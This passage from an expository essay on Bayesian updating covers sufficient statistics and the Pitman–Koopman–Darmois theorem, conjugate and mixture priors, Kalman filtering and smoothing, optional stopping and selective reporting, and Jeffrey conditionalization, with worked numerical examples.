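A batch reasoner adds 6 to τ and 2 to ν in one step and also gets N(2, 1/3). If the readings had come in the opposite order, the sequential reasoner would have had N(2, 1/2) instead of N(1, 1/2) after the first reading, but would still have ended with N(2, 1/3).

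Two readings of 3, or readings of 100 and −94, would also have led to N(2, 1/3). She assumes the errors have variance 1, so only the sum of the readings affects her beliefs about θ. If she were unsure of the variance, she would also need the sum of squares, which is 18 for the two readings of 3, 20 for the readings of 2 and 4, and 18,836 for the readings of 100 and −94.

### The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem

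Conversely, under certain conditions, only exponential families have sufficient statistics of fixed size. This result is the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem. R. A. Fisher had stated the idea before Georges Darmois published a version in French in 1935. E. J. G. Pitman's version followed in 1936, as did Koopman's *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*.

Dudley's version applies to observations that are independent and identically distributed given θ. Every density in the model must be positive throughout the same connected region and have continuous, bounded first derivatives. If, for some sample size n, there is a continuous sufficient statistic of k numbers with k < n, then the model is an exponential family and t(x) needs at most k entries. A summary that stays at k numbers as the data grow satisfies k < n once there are k + 1 observations.

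Dudley omits the proof because of its length, but a simplified argument for two observations, x and y, and a one-number summary T shows the idea. Fix a reference value θ₀, and let r(x, θ) be the logarithm of p(x | θ)/p(x | θ₀). If T is sufficient, the sum r(x, θ) + r(y, θ) depends on the data only through T. Now increase x slightly and adjust y so that T stays the same. The sum must also stay the same, for every θ. How far y has to move depends only on T, so the slope of r at x divided by its slope at y must be the same for every θ. The slopes for different values of θ are therefore multiples of a single function of x. Integrating gives

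r(x, θ) = c(θ)t(x) + d(θ)

for some functions c, t and d, and this is an exponential family.

Independence makes the log-likelihood a sum with one term per observation, and identical distributions make every term the same function. If the distributions differ, a summary of fixed size can be enough even when the models for a few observations are not exponential families. Suppose a laboratory takes its first reading with an old instrument, whose errors need not follow an exponential family, and all later readings with a new one, whose errors are normal. It can store the first reading, the sum of the later readings and their count, and this summary never grows.

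The densities must be positive on a common region so that r is finite everywhere. The region must be connected because otherwise a single sum can carry two pieces of information. In Dudley's example, each observation falls between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. One parameter sets the probability of the lower interval, and another the shape of the density within each interval. The sum of two observations is below 2 if both are in the lower interval, between 2 and 4 if there is one in each, and above 4 if both are in the upper interval. The sum therefore also determines how many observations fell in each interval, and it is sufficient on its own, although t(x) needs two entries in this model. The same approach works for any given number of observations if the intervals are spaced far enough apart.

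The argument also takes derivatives, and statisticians have studied how much smoothness it needs. According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), Pitman and Koopman assumed that the density was differentiable in both x and θ. Eugene Dynkin later proved that if the densities have continuous derivatives, a sufficient statistic can keep less than the sorted data only if the densities form an exponential family. Denny (1969), in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics*, showed that this can fail for densities that are only Lipschitz, meaning that their steepness is limited but they may have corners. *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families* (Hipp, 1974) puts the smoothness condition on the statistic instead. If a locally Lipschitz statistic reduces two or more observations to one real number, and the densities are positive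 on the whole real line, the statistic can be sufficient only in an exponential family.

### How one number can hold a whole record

The theorem would be false without a condition like this on the statistic, because a single real number can encode any amount of data. Dudley illustrates this by alternating the digits of two numbers between 0 and 1. For example, 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536, from which we can recover both. The same method works for a thousand numbers, so every model would have a "one-dimensional" sufficient statistic. This would save no memory, since the combined number has as many digits as the originals put together.

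Requiring continuity rules out this code, because a tiny change in the data can cause a large jump in the combined number. For example, if the second number is 0.2222, changing the first from 0.4999 to 0.5000 moves the combined number from 0.42929292 to 0.52020202.

Even requiring the summary to be continuous isn't quite enough. Dudley cites a continuous function, constructed by J. L. Denny in 1964, that turns any fixed number of real numbers into one and gives different results for different inputs except on a set of probability zero. It is therefore sufficient in the usual sense for every model with densities. Dudley's theorem excludes it by requiring the likelihood to factor at every possible data set, including those with probability zero. Hipp's Lipschitz condition limits how fast the summary can change.

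With discrete data, requiring a summary to be continuous doesn't stop one whole number from encoding any finite list of whole numbers, so counting the summary's dimensions doesn't show whether it compresses the data. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, instead considers whether the observations can be recovered from the summary. Suppose there are countably many possible observations, each with positive probability for every θ. If the model is not an exponential family, there is an infinite set of possible records on which every sufficient statistic determines all the observations apart from their order.

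### A moving boundary

Suppose independent observations are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown θ. Each has density 1/θ if it is below θ and zero otherwise. The likelihood of n observations is therefore 1/θⁿ for every θ above the largest observation, and zero for every other θ. The largest observation and n are sufficient, however large n becomes.

Suppose the prior density is proportional to 1/θ² above 1. If the reasoner observes 3, 7 and 5, her posterior density is proportional to 1/θ⁵ above 7, and the probability that θ exceeds 10 is (7/10)⁴, or 24 per cent. To update, she adds 1 to the count and replaces the maximum if the new observation is larger. The prior is conjugate, but the model isn't an exponential family, because an observation of 7 rules out every θ below 7. In an exponential family, an observation that is possible for one θ is possible for all of them.

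The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys included the theorem in his *Theory of Probability* without requiring the densities to be positive in the same places. The uniform distribution, which he discusses in the same book, is a counterexample to that version, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) limits the claim to families with common support, meaning the same observations are possible for every θ.

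Few such exceptions have a one-number summary. Clarke and Ghosal (2008), in *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics*, report that when the range of possible observations expands or shrinks as θ changes, a single real number can be sufficient only if the density inside the range has the form g(θ)h(x). This means θ moves the boundaries and rescales the density but doesn't change its shape. A summary of several numbers can also be sufficient in some models where θ changes the shape. For example, if the density is proportional to exp(−θx) between 0 and θ, the reasoner can store the maximum, the sum and the count.

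When changing the parameter moves both ends of the range of possible observations in the same direction, one number is usually too few to summarize the data. For observations uniformly distributed between θ and θ + 1, the likelihood is 1 for θ from the maximum minus 1 to the minimum, and zero elsewhere, so the reasoner needs both the minimum and the maximum. Observations of 3.1 and 4.0 show that θ is between 3.0 and 3.1, while observations of 3.5 and 3.6 show only that it is between 2.6 and 3.5.

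### The Cauchy distribution

The Cauchy distribution has a single peak, like the normal, but extreme values are much more common. Its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)), where θ is the location of the peak. The density is smooth and positive everywhere, and the Cauchy distributions with different values of θ don't form an exponential family, so the theorem implies that no well-behaved summary of fixed size is sufficient.

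For this model we can also show directly that nothing shorter than the sorted data is enough. Up to a constant factor, one over the likelihood is the product of 1 + (xⱼ − θ)² over all the observations, which is a polynomial in θ with roots xⱼ ± √−1. Anyone who knows the likelihood up to a constant factor can find these roots and recover every observation, but not their order. Since the likelihood up to a constant factor is minimal sufficient, the sorted data are too.

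With Cauchy errors, keeping only the sum of the readings would lose information. Readings of −5 and 5 have the same sum as two readings of 0, and with normal errors both pairs have the same effect on beliefs about θ. With Cauchy errors, two readings of 0 give a likelihood with one peak at 0, while readings of −5 and 5 give a likelihood with peaks near −4.9 and 4.9, each almost seven times as high as its value at 0. From readings of −5 and 5, the reasoner should conclude that one is probably far off, although she can't tell which.

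Many other distributions behave like the Cauchy. *Minimal sufficient statistics in location-scale parameter models* (Mattner, 2000) considers n observations from a density f whose centre and spread are both unknown. Under a mild condition on f, either log f is a polynomial of degree less than n or the sorted data are minimal sufficient. The normal distribution has a shorter summary because its log density is quadratic. So does a density proportional to exp(−x⁴) once there are at least five observations, and a statistician can then store the sums of the first four powers and the count. The logarithm of the Cauchy density is not a polynomial of any degree, so the sorted data are minimal sufficient for every n.

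A reasoner with Cauchy data needs to keep only one number if she knows that θ is either 0 or 5. Her posterior is then the odds between the two values, and each reading x multiplies the odds in favour of 5 by (1 + x²)/(1 + (x − 5)²). This is consistent with the theorem because any finite list of distributions with the same support is an exponential family, with the logarithms of their density ratios as the entries of t(x). She needs the whole record of Cauchy data only when θ can take infinitely many values.

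### Processes that grow with the data

A Gaussian process is a prior over an unknown function, and a Dirichlet process is a prior over an unknown distribution. Both are conjugate, since updating a Gaussian process on measurements with normal errors gives another Gaussian process, and updating a Dirichlet process gives another Dirichlet process. But even with a conjugate prior, the summary can still grow as more data arrive.

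A Dirichlet process gains one unit of weight at every observed value, so if the bank measures its losses exactly and no two are equal, it must store all n values. The sum of the losses is not enough, because the bank wants to learn the shape of the distribution, and any two different collections of losses lead to different posteriors. If the bank rounds losses to the nearest dollar and none exceeds $10,000, there are about 10,000 possible values, so it never needs more than about 10,000 counts. This limit is fixed, but it saves no space until the bank has thousands of bad loans.

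Suppose a reasoner uses a Gaussian process to learn the temperature at each point along a road. After n noisy measurements at different points, the expected temperature at a new point is the prior expectation plus n correction terms, one for each measurement, so in general she has to keep the location and result of every measurement.

Lê notes that updating such a process one measurement at a time is equivalent to the Kalman filter, which engineers value for its constant memory. The memory stays constant because a Kalman filter usually tracks a fixed number of unknowns. Suppose ten thermometers stand at fixed points along the road, and the reasoner only wants to know the temperatures there. She can store ten means, ten variances and 45 covariances, and these 65 numbers are enough however many readings she takes. If someone drives along the road taking readings at new points, each new point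 adds an unknown, and she has to store more numbers.

### Convenience and belief

*A Compendium of Conjugate Priors* credits Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer with formalising conjugate priors in 1961, using sufficient statistics of fixed dimension. These priors appealed mainly because they gave a posterior without difficult integrals. However, the *Compendium* warns against choosing a prior just because it makes the mathematics easy, since a prior should describe what the experimenter knew before the experiment. *Priors*, a 2021 blog post, calls conjugate priors a "mathematical curiosity" that is occasionally slightly useful.

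In an exponential family, the sum of t(x) and the count are sufficient for every prior, so a reasoner can save memory without a conjugate prior. She can keep those two totals and combine them with any prior when she needs an answer. A conjugate prior saves her the work of integrating. Diaconis and Ylvisaker make a related point about the usual definition of a conjugate family, which requires only that updating a prior in the family gives another member of it. If we multiply every beta density by any one positive, bounded function and rescale each product to have total probability 1, the new family also meets this definition, but it need not make the integrals any easier.

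Zabell asks how Bayesians can justify conjugate priors on grounds other than convenience, and uses Johnson's postulate to justify Dirichlet priors. Diaconis and Ylvisaker offer a justification that covers many other models. With a conjugate prior, the reasoner's estimate of the average observation is linear in the data: it is a weighted average of her prior guess and the sample average, with fixed weights. Diaconis and Ylvisaker prove that, under certain conditions, only conjugate priors have this property. For continuous data whose possible values include an interval, if the estimate is linear after a single observation, the prior must be conjugate, unless she was certain of θ from the start.

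For coin flips, evenly spaced predictions at one sample size are not enough to show that the prior is a beta distribution. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 75 or 25 per cent, with both equally likely at first. After two flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on whether there have been zero, one or two heads. These values are evenly spaced, as they would be with a beta prior. After three flips, the possible values are about 0.27, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.73, which are not evenly spaced.

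People often wouldn't accept the assumption of linearity. If the reasoner with an N(0, 1) prior and an instrument with error variance 1 gets a first reading of 10, her posterior is N(5, 1/2), so she is about 95 per cent sure that θ is between 3.6 and 6.4. Neither her prior nor the reading alone made those values plausible. Most people would instead suspect that either the prior or the instrument was wrong.

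### Mixtures of conjugate priors

If the reasoner doubts her prior, she can use a mixture, a weighted average of several conjugate priors, though her estimate will then no longer be linear in the data. Suppose she gives weight 0.9 to N(0, 1) and weight 0.1 to N(0, 100), which allows for much larger values of θ. A reading of 10 is far more probable under the wider prior, so that prior receives nearly all the weight, and her posterior is close to N(9.9, 0.99). After a reading of 1, the narrow prior's weight rises to 0.98, and her estimate is 0.51, almost the same as the 0.5 she would have reached with the narrow prior alone.

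Mixtures stay tractable because each component updates separately. *Mixture priors*, a set of lecture slides, derives the update rule. Each component becomes its own posterior, its weight is multiplied by the probability of the data under that component, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. The slides use the example of a coin that lands heads either about a third or about two thirds of the time. An average of Beta(10, 20) and Beta(20, 10) has peaks near both values, which no single beta distribution does.

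*Using a Mixture of Conjugate Priors* (2007) describes a coin that may be roughly fair or biased towards heads. The prior gives equal weight to Beta(20, 20) and Beta(30, 10), and 30 flips produce 20 heads.

| Component | Weight before | Weight after | Beliefs after | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roughly fair | 0.5 | 0.35 | Beta(40, 30) | 0.57 |
| biased | 0.5 | 0.65 | Beta(50, 20) | 0.71 |

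The probability of heads on the next flip is the weighted average, about 0.66. The number of components stays at two after any number of flips.

With enough components, a mixture can approximate any prior as closely as one likes. For a coin, a beta distribution with large parameters is a narrow spike, so one can place many spikes between 0 and 1 and weight each by the prior probability nearby. This is a good answer to the objection that conjugate priors can't express what people believe, but a close match between priors doesn't guarantee a close match between posteriors. Suppose someone gives probability 0.001 to a two-headed coin and otherwise has a uniform prior. A uniform prior differs from hers by at most 0.001 in the probability of any event. But after 1,000 heads in a row, she gives the two-headed coin a probability of about one half, while someone with the uniform prior still gives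 it zero.

With a mixture prior, the reasoner is unsure which component is right, but the same one applies to every observation. The posterior can grow much larger if the data themselves come from a mixture. Suppose each reading independently has a 10 per cent chance of coming from a faulty measurement with a much larger error variance. After one reading, the posterior has two components, one for a good reading and one for a faulty reading. Each splits again at the next reading, so after 20 readings there are 2²⁰ components, more than a million. The posterior can still replace the data, but the 20 readings are a much shorter description of it.

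## When earlier observations still matter

When observations depend on each other even given θ, the likelihood of the next one can't be calculated from θ alone. The general recursion still turns the old posterior into the new one, but the reasoner also has to keep whatever part of the past this likelihood depends on.

### Observations that depend on the ones before

Suppose again that each day's weather, wet or dry, repeats the previous day's with probability θ. After 11 days with seven repeats and three changes, a reasoner who started with a uniform prior has a Beta(8, 4) posterior for θ. Suppose tomorrow is wet. She then updates to Beta(9, 4) if today was also wet, since that adds a repeat, or to Beta(8, 5) if today was dry, since that adds a change. To update, she needs today's weather as well as the posterior, but she can discard the earlier days.

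The same thing happens when each measurement equals an unknown multiplier w times the previous one, plus a normal error with variance 1. Suppose the prior for w is N(0, 1). Measurements of 1 and then 2 lead to the posterior N(1, 1/2), and so do measurements of −1 and then −2. If the next measurement is 3, the posterior becomes N(4/3, 1/6) after 1 and 2, because 3 looks like a continued rise, but N(−2/3, 1/6) after −1 and −2, because the sign has flipped.

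This is an autoregressive model of order one. In a model of order d, each measurement is a weighted sum of the previous d measurements plus an error. Särkkä and Svensson's *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (2023) shows how to learn the weights one measurement at a time, treating the previous d measurements as known inputs. The reasoner keeps the last d measurements and a joint posterior over the d weights. Each new measurement replaces the oldest one she has kept, so the amount she stores doesn't grow.

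The recursion still works with this kind of dependence, but she has to carry a larger state, and how much larger depends on the model. With the clerk who copies a first head into the third line, she has to remember the first flip only until she has read the third line. If each observation could depend on all the earlier ones in an irregular way, she would have to keep the whole record.

### Counting the same evidence twice

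A reader starts with even odds that a company is about to be sold. A newspaper would report a sale with probability 0.8 if one is coming and 0.2 if not, so its report has a Bayes factor of 4. When she reads the report, her odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. A second newspaper then carries the story.

If she treats this as another Bayes factor of 4, her odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. But suppose the second newspaper reprints whatever the first one publishes. Given the first report, the second was certain to appear whether or not the company is for sale, so its Bayes factor is 1 and her odds should stay at 4 to 1.

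In general, the Bayes factor for the second report has to be conditional on the first:

P(second report | sale, first report) ÷ P(second report | no sale, first report)

The two newspapers could also be partly independent. Suppose that half the time the second newspaper copies the first, and otherwise it investigates for itself with the same reliability. The probability of the second report is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if there is a sale and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if there isn't. The Bayes factor is 1.5, which raises the odds to 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86.

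The error from double counting grows quickly. If ten newspapers carry the same story and the reader counts each one separately, her odds pass a million to 1. Her mistake is to model the reports as independent given the truth about the sale. Comparing sequential with batch updating won't reveal this mistake, because both give the same wrong answer.

Her posterior of 4 to 1 doesn't record which source it came from, so she has to either remember the source separately or include it among her unknowns. The shopkeeper whose scale had a fixed error did the latter by keeping a joint posterior over the parcel's weight and the error. After a first reading of 12 kg, reweighing the parcel on the same scale is certain to give 12 kg again, so the second reading changes nothing. If she had treated the errors in the two readings as independent, she would have moved her estimate from 11 kg to 11.33 kg and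 cut its variance from 1/2 to 1/3 without having learned anything.

### A quantity that moves

Observations can also depend on different values of θ. The bank's posterior for the default rate is the right prior for next year's loans if the two years have the same default rate. If the two rates are unrelated, the earlier loans are irrelevant. Usually the rates are related but not equal, and the bank needs a joint distribution for them, which describes how far apart they are likely to be.

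The form of this distribution affects what the bank should carry forward. If the yearly rates vary independently around a stable average, an old year is as informative about next year as a recent one, and the bank should keep its beliefs about the average and the spread. If the rate drifts, so that each year starts where the last one ended, recent years matter more and the bank should keep its beliefs about the current rate.

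Särkkä and Svensson's book is about quantities that drift. They call the moving quantity the state. Their models make two assumptions: given the current state, the next state doesn't depend on anything earlier, and each measurement depends only on the state at the time. Under these assumptions, the reasoner alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, she works out what her current beliefs imply about the next state:

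p(next state | past data) = ∫ p(next state | current state) × p(current state | past data) d(current state)

In the update step, she uses this prediction as the prior and applies Bayes' rule to the new measurement.

Every distribution in the cycle is normal if the state changes linearly, the measurements are linear in the state, and the prior and all the errors are normal. The two steps then reduce to arithmetic on means and variances, which is the Kalman filter. Suppose the reasoner's belief about today's state is N(0, 1). Between today and tomorrow, the state moves by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1. Tomorrow's measurement is 3, and its error has variance 2.

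| Step | Allowing for drift | Treating the state as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| belief today | N(0, 1) | N(0, 1) |
| prediction for tomorrow | N(0, 2) | N(0, 1) |
| after a measurement of 3 | N(1.5, 1) | N(1, 2/3) |

The prediction step adds the variance of the drift to the variance of her belief, giving 2. The update then moves the mean a fraction of the way towards the measurement. This fraction, called the gain, is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted variance and the error variance, so here it is 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. The variance falls by the same fraction, from 2 to 1. Without the prediction step, the gain would be only 1/3, her estimate would move too little, and she would be too confident in it.

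The difference grows with time. With these numbers, the variance rises to 2 and falls back to 1 in every cycle, so the filter's estimate always moves halfway to the latest measurement. Someone who treats the state as fixed gives each measurement less weight than the one before. After 100 measurements, her estimate moves less than 1 per cent of the way towards the next one, although the state may by then be far from where it started.

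When the state drifts, the order of the measurements matters. Starting from N(0, 1), measurements of 0 and then 3 leave the filter with a mean of 1.5, while 3 and then 0 leave it with a mean of 0.75. (For a fixed state, the mean is 0.75 in both cases.) This difference is correct because the later measurement gives more information about the current state. Batch equivalence still holds, since the reasoner would reach the same belief about the present by applying Bayes' rule to the entire path of the state and all the measurements at once. But as Särkkä and Svensson point out, the computation at each step would then grow as the data accumulated, while the filter's stays constant.

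Assuming that the next state depends only on the current one is less restrictive than it sounds, because the state can include several quantities. For example, where a car is likely to be in a second depends on both its position and its velocity. Särkkä and Svensson therefore track a car with a state of four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, although the measurements give only position. In their simulation, the typical error of the raw measurements was 0.77, and the filter reduced it to 0.43.

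Sometimes past measurements influence the system. An engineer who adjusts a heater after each temperature reading changes the temperatures that follow. Bannai and Kurisaki prove that the predict-then-update cycle still works with this kind of feedback, provided that the prediction and the likelihood take account of the past observations. Besides her beliefs about the current temperature, the engineer has to keep the information she uses to set the heater. This may be only the latest reading or, if she uses the average of all the readings so far, their sum and their number.

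### Forecasting the future and revising the past

The reasoner can make any forecast from her belief about the present state. Starting from N(1.5, 1), she repeats the prediction step once for each day ahead, which gives N(1.5, 2) for the state one day later and N(1.5, 11) for the state ten days later. She doesn't need the old measurements because, given the present state, they contain no further information about the future.

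Earlier observations contain information about the past, and so do new measurements. Before the measurement of 3, the reasoner's belief about the earlier state was N(0, 1). The measurement moved her estimate of the new state from the predicted 0 to 1.5. This change could have come from an error in her earlier estimate or from drift, and since both have variance 1, she attributes half to each. Her belief about the earlier state becomes N(0.75, 0.75). Updating beliefs about past states with later data is called smoothing.

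To do this, she needs to know what she believed at the time. Suppose a colleague started with N(3, 1) and then got a measurement of 0. The colleague's belief about the new state is also N(1.5, 1), so the two will make the same forecasts from then on if they see the same new data. But the colleague's smoothed belief about the earlier state is N(2.25, 0.75). Nobody could work out from N(1.5, 1) alone whether the earlier state was probably near 0.75 or near 2.25.

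For the models that the Kalman filter handles, the standard method is the Rauch–Tung–Striebel smoother, published in 1965. It first runs the filter to the end of the data, storing the mean and variance from each step. Then it works backwards, correcting each stored belief using the corrected belief about the next step. The backward pass doesn't use the measurements again, but the storage needed grows with every step. If the reasoner knows in advance that only one past moment will matter to her, she can avoid this growth by adding the state at that moment to her current unknowns. She then carries two means, two variances and a covariance, however many measurements follow.

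Smoothing can improve accuracy. In Särkkä and Svensson's simulation of the car, it reduced the typical error from 0.43 to 0.27. In another of their examples, a communication channel switches between periods with few errors and periods with many. The filter misidentified the hidden state 11 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the smoother. When θ is fixed, as in the coin example, it has the same value at every time, so filtering and smoothing give the same result.

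### Deciding when to stop

The data can also determine when sampling stops. Suppose an experimenter reports nine heads and three tails, with the last flip a tail. She may have planned to flip 12 times or to stop at the third tail. Under either plan, this sequence has probability θ⁹(1 − θ)³, so a uniform prior gives a Beta(10, 4) posterior.

Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short general proof. The full observation consists of the data and the fact that the experimenter stopped there. Its probability is

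p(data, stopped | θ) = p(stopped | data, θ) × p(data | θ)

If the stopping rule depends only on the data, the data determine whether she stops, so the first factor is 1 for every θ and drops out of the posterior. The factor also drops out if the rule involves chance, for example if she rolls a die after each flip and stops on a six. It is then less than 1, but still the same for every θ. The factor does not drop out if the decision to stop uses other information about θ. For example, if a colleague who knows the coin's bias tells her when to stop, that advice is also evidence about θ.

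Unlike Bayesian updating, a classical significance test can depend on the plan for when to stop collecting data. A p-value is the probability, if the coin is fair, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so it depends on results that could have occurred but didn't. Suppose 12 flips give nine heads and three tails, and the last flip is a tail. If the plan was to flip 12 times, the p-value is the probability of nine or more heads, which is 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, it is the probability of nine or more heads before that tail, which is 0.033. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the same flips are significant evidence of a bias towards heads only under the second plan.

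A Bayesian ignores the experimenter's plan for when to stop collecting data. This seems strange, and many people think the plan should matter. An experimenter who wants to show that a coin is biased can calculate an ordinary p-value after every flip and stop once the data support her. This will eventually work even with a fair coin, and *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) calls it cheating.

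The Bayesian reply in that paper is that the stopping rule makes favourable data more likely under both hypotheses, and so leaves the ratio of the two probabilities unchanged. Suppose an experimenter flips one of the two coins that land heads 75 and 25 per cent of the time, and stops when heads are two ahead. The Bayes factor in favour of the 75 per cent coin is then 3 × 3, or 9. She is certain to reach this point eventually with the 75 per cent coin. With the 25 per cent coin, the probability of ever being one head ahead is 1/3, so the probability of ever being two ahead is 1/9. If each coin is equally likely at the start, nine out of ten experiments that reach this point used the 75 per cent coin, so the odds of 9 to 1 are correct even though she planned to keep flipping until she reached them.

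Hendriksen and colleagues prove both parts of this in general. When the two hypotheses start with equal probability, experiments that stop at a Bayes factor of c come from the favoured hypothesis c times as often as from the other. When a hypothesis such as "the coin is fair", which fixes all the probabilities, is true, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An experimenter who tries to mislead a Bayesian by choosing when to stop will therefore usually fail.

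### How far the reply goes

The guarantees are weaker when the hypothesis leaves a quantity unspecified, such as the variance of the measurements. They hold on average over the prior for that quantity, but may fail for particular values. Hendriksen and colleagues identify an important class of exceptions, which includes the Bayesian version of the t-test, a standard test of whether a mean is zero. With the right prior for the unknown standard deviation, the guarantees hold whatever its true value, as long as the stopping rule doesn't depend on the scale of the measurements. This condition allows stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20, but not when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20.

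*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) simulates t-tests in which the true mean under the alternative hypothesis is one fixed value instead of a random draw from the prior. The calculated odds were somewhat inaccurate even with a fixed sample size. They were much less accurate with optional stopping, and experiments that stopped early overstated the odds considerably. The odds are only meant to be right on average over the prior, so a Bayesian who believes her prior can reasonably accept these errors. But many researchers choose a prior for convenience, and Hendriksen and colleagues advise them to be cautious when much depends on the result, as in a clinical trial.

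Some standard priors depend on the stopping rule. Jeffreys's rule for constructing a prior gives Beta(1/2, 1/2) for a fixed number of flips. If the plan is to stop at the third tail, the rule gives, in effect, Beta(1/2, 0). After nine heads and three tails, the probability of another head is 0.73 under the first plan and 0.76 under the second. The stopping rule still cancels from the likelihood, but it now affects the result through the prior. It has no such effect if the reasoner chose her prior before hearing about the plan and for reasons unrelated to it.

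### Reports that leave things out

The Bayesian reply assumes that the experimenter reports every flip. Suppose she gives up whenever she reaches 20 flips without heads getting two ahead, starts again with the same coin, and reports only the run that succeeds. Each attempt is nine times as likely to succeed with the 75 per cent coin as with the 25 per cent coin. But if she can try as often as she likes, she will eventually succeed with either coin. A reader who knows she works this way should give the report a Bayes factor of 1.

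A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Eliezer's example on Bayesian statistics is wr oops*, makes the same distinction. An experimenter's motives don't matter if she truthfully reports all the data. If she reports only a favourable part and claims it is all the data, a reader who thinks such deception unlikely will reach the wrong conclusion.

A source can mislead without saying anything false. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a LessWrong essay, describes a reporter who watches ten flips of a coin and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth were heads. The coin favours either heads or tails, and both are equally likely at first. Each head doubles the odds that it favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the reporter had decided in advance to report those three flips, the odds become 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If he reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must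 have been tails, so the odds become 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

The reporter's words are the same in both cases, but their likelihood is different. The reader has observed that he chose to make this report, so to calculate its likelihood she needs a model of how he chooses what to say as well as a model of the coin.

Suppose she doesn't know how he chooses, and thinks he is equally likely to have picked three flips at random beforehand or to mention only heads. The report then leaves her odds at about 1.05 to 1, so she has learned almost nothing about the coin. But what she should believe about the coin now depends on how he chose what to report. If she later finds out that he picked the flips beforehand, her odds should go to 8 to 1, and if she finds out that he mentions only heads, they should go to 1 to 16. She can make either correction without going back to the report if she has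 kept a joint posterior over the coin and the reporter, but not if she has kept only the odds of 1.05 to 1.

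## When the evidence is itself uncertain

In the updates so far, the reasoner has learned something with certainty, for example that a flip landed heads or that a scale read 12 kg. Conditionalization assumes this, since it raises the probability of the evidence to 1. But people are often unsure of what they have seen. Someone who glances at a sock in dim light may become fairly confident that it is red rather than green, without being able to name anything she learned with certainty.

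### Jeffrey conditionalization

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in 1965. Suppose an experience changes the probability of E to x. Under Jeffrey conditionalization, the new probability of any hypothesis H is

P′(H) = P(H | E) × x + P(H | not E) × (1 − x)

If x is 1, the second term disappears and the rule is ordinary conditionalization. If the experience bears on more than two alternatives, the formula has one term for each.

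Suppose two socks, each red or green, are lying on a chair. They are probably a pair, so a reasoner gives probability 0.4 to both being red, 0.4 to both being green, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed combinations. A glance at the left sock raises her probability that it is red from 0.5 to 0.8. The right sock is red with probability 0.8 if the left one is, and 0.2 if it isn't, so her new probability that the right sock is red is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

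The glance changed how probable it is that the left sock is red, but not what she would conclude about the right sock if she knew the left one's colour. Under this condition, called rigidity, P(H | E) and P(H | not E) stay the same for every H. *A Further Look at the Bayes Blind Spot* (2022) points out that rigidity is equivalent to Jeffrey's formula. The new probability of H always equals P′(H | E) × x + P′(H | not E) × (1 − x), and rigidity lets us replace the new conditional probabilities with the old ones. Conversely, the formula gives "H and E" a probability of P(H | E) × x, and dividing by x shows that P′(H | E) equals P(H | E).

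Rigidity is reasonable if the experience bears on other matters only through E. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) make this precise in *Jeffrey Pooling*. Let E* be a full description of the experience. If H is independent of E* given E, and also given not-E, then conditionalizing on E* gives the same result as first finding the new probability of E and then applying Jeffrey's formula. The condition would fail if the reasoner had also seen the right sock's toe during her glance.

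She could then conditionalize on E*, if she had prior probabilities for it. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that she may never have considered how probable that exact visual impression was, and that the calculation can be demanding even if she has. *Bayes rules all* (Gyenis 2014) shows that we can always add a suitable proposition to her beliefs when there are finitely many alternatives. For the left sock, it could be any E* with probability 0.8 if the sock is red and 0.2 if it is green. Conditionalizing on it raises her probability that the sock is red from 0.5 to 0.8. With infinitely many alternatives this can fail, because conditionalizing on E* never multiplies a probability by more than 1/P(E*). It can't turn probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on into 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, since the required multipliers grow without limit.

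Gyenis concludes that Jeffrey's rule is a special kind of Bayesian learning. The mathematics supports this, but we chose the probabilities of E* after the fact to give the right answer, so the reasoner can't use them to work out how much a glance should change her beliefs.

### Why the order can matter

After the left sock, she glances at the right one and ends up with a probability of 0.3 that it is red. Jeffrey's rule lowers her probability for the left sock from 0.8 to about 0.63. If she had looked at the right sock first, setting her probability for it to 0.3 would have lowered the left sock's from 0.5 to 0.38. Setting the left sock's to 0.8 would then have raised the right sock's from 0.3 to about 0.52. Her final beliefs therefore depend on the order in which she enters the same two numbers, which can't happen when she conditionalizes on certain evidence.

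The sock she looks at last keeps exactly the probability she entered for it. If she looks at the same sock twice, the second probability replaces the first. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) warns that later evidence can "overwrite" earlier evidence in this way. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) finds that order also matters in a more general version of the rule, where the new beliefs are a weighted average of several Bayesian updates.

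Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 exactly when the order of updates makes no difference to someone who enters new probabilities. In this example, updating on the left sock's colour must leave the probabilities for the right sock's colour unchanged, and vice versa. This would hold if the two colours were independent, but the reasoner thinks the socks are probably a pair.

### Whether the two orders use the same evidence

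Most of the literature since then has argued that the two orders don't involve the same evidence. In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner separates two principles behind the worry. One is that learning the same things in a different order should lead to the same beliefs. The other is that two people have learned the same thing about E if they end up with the same probability for E. Wagner accepts the first and calls the second "profoundly mistaken". Rudolf Carnap had already explained why in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s: the new probability of E reflects everything the reasoner knows, including what she knew before the latest experience.

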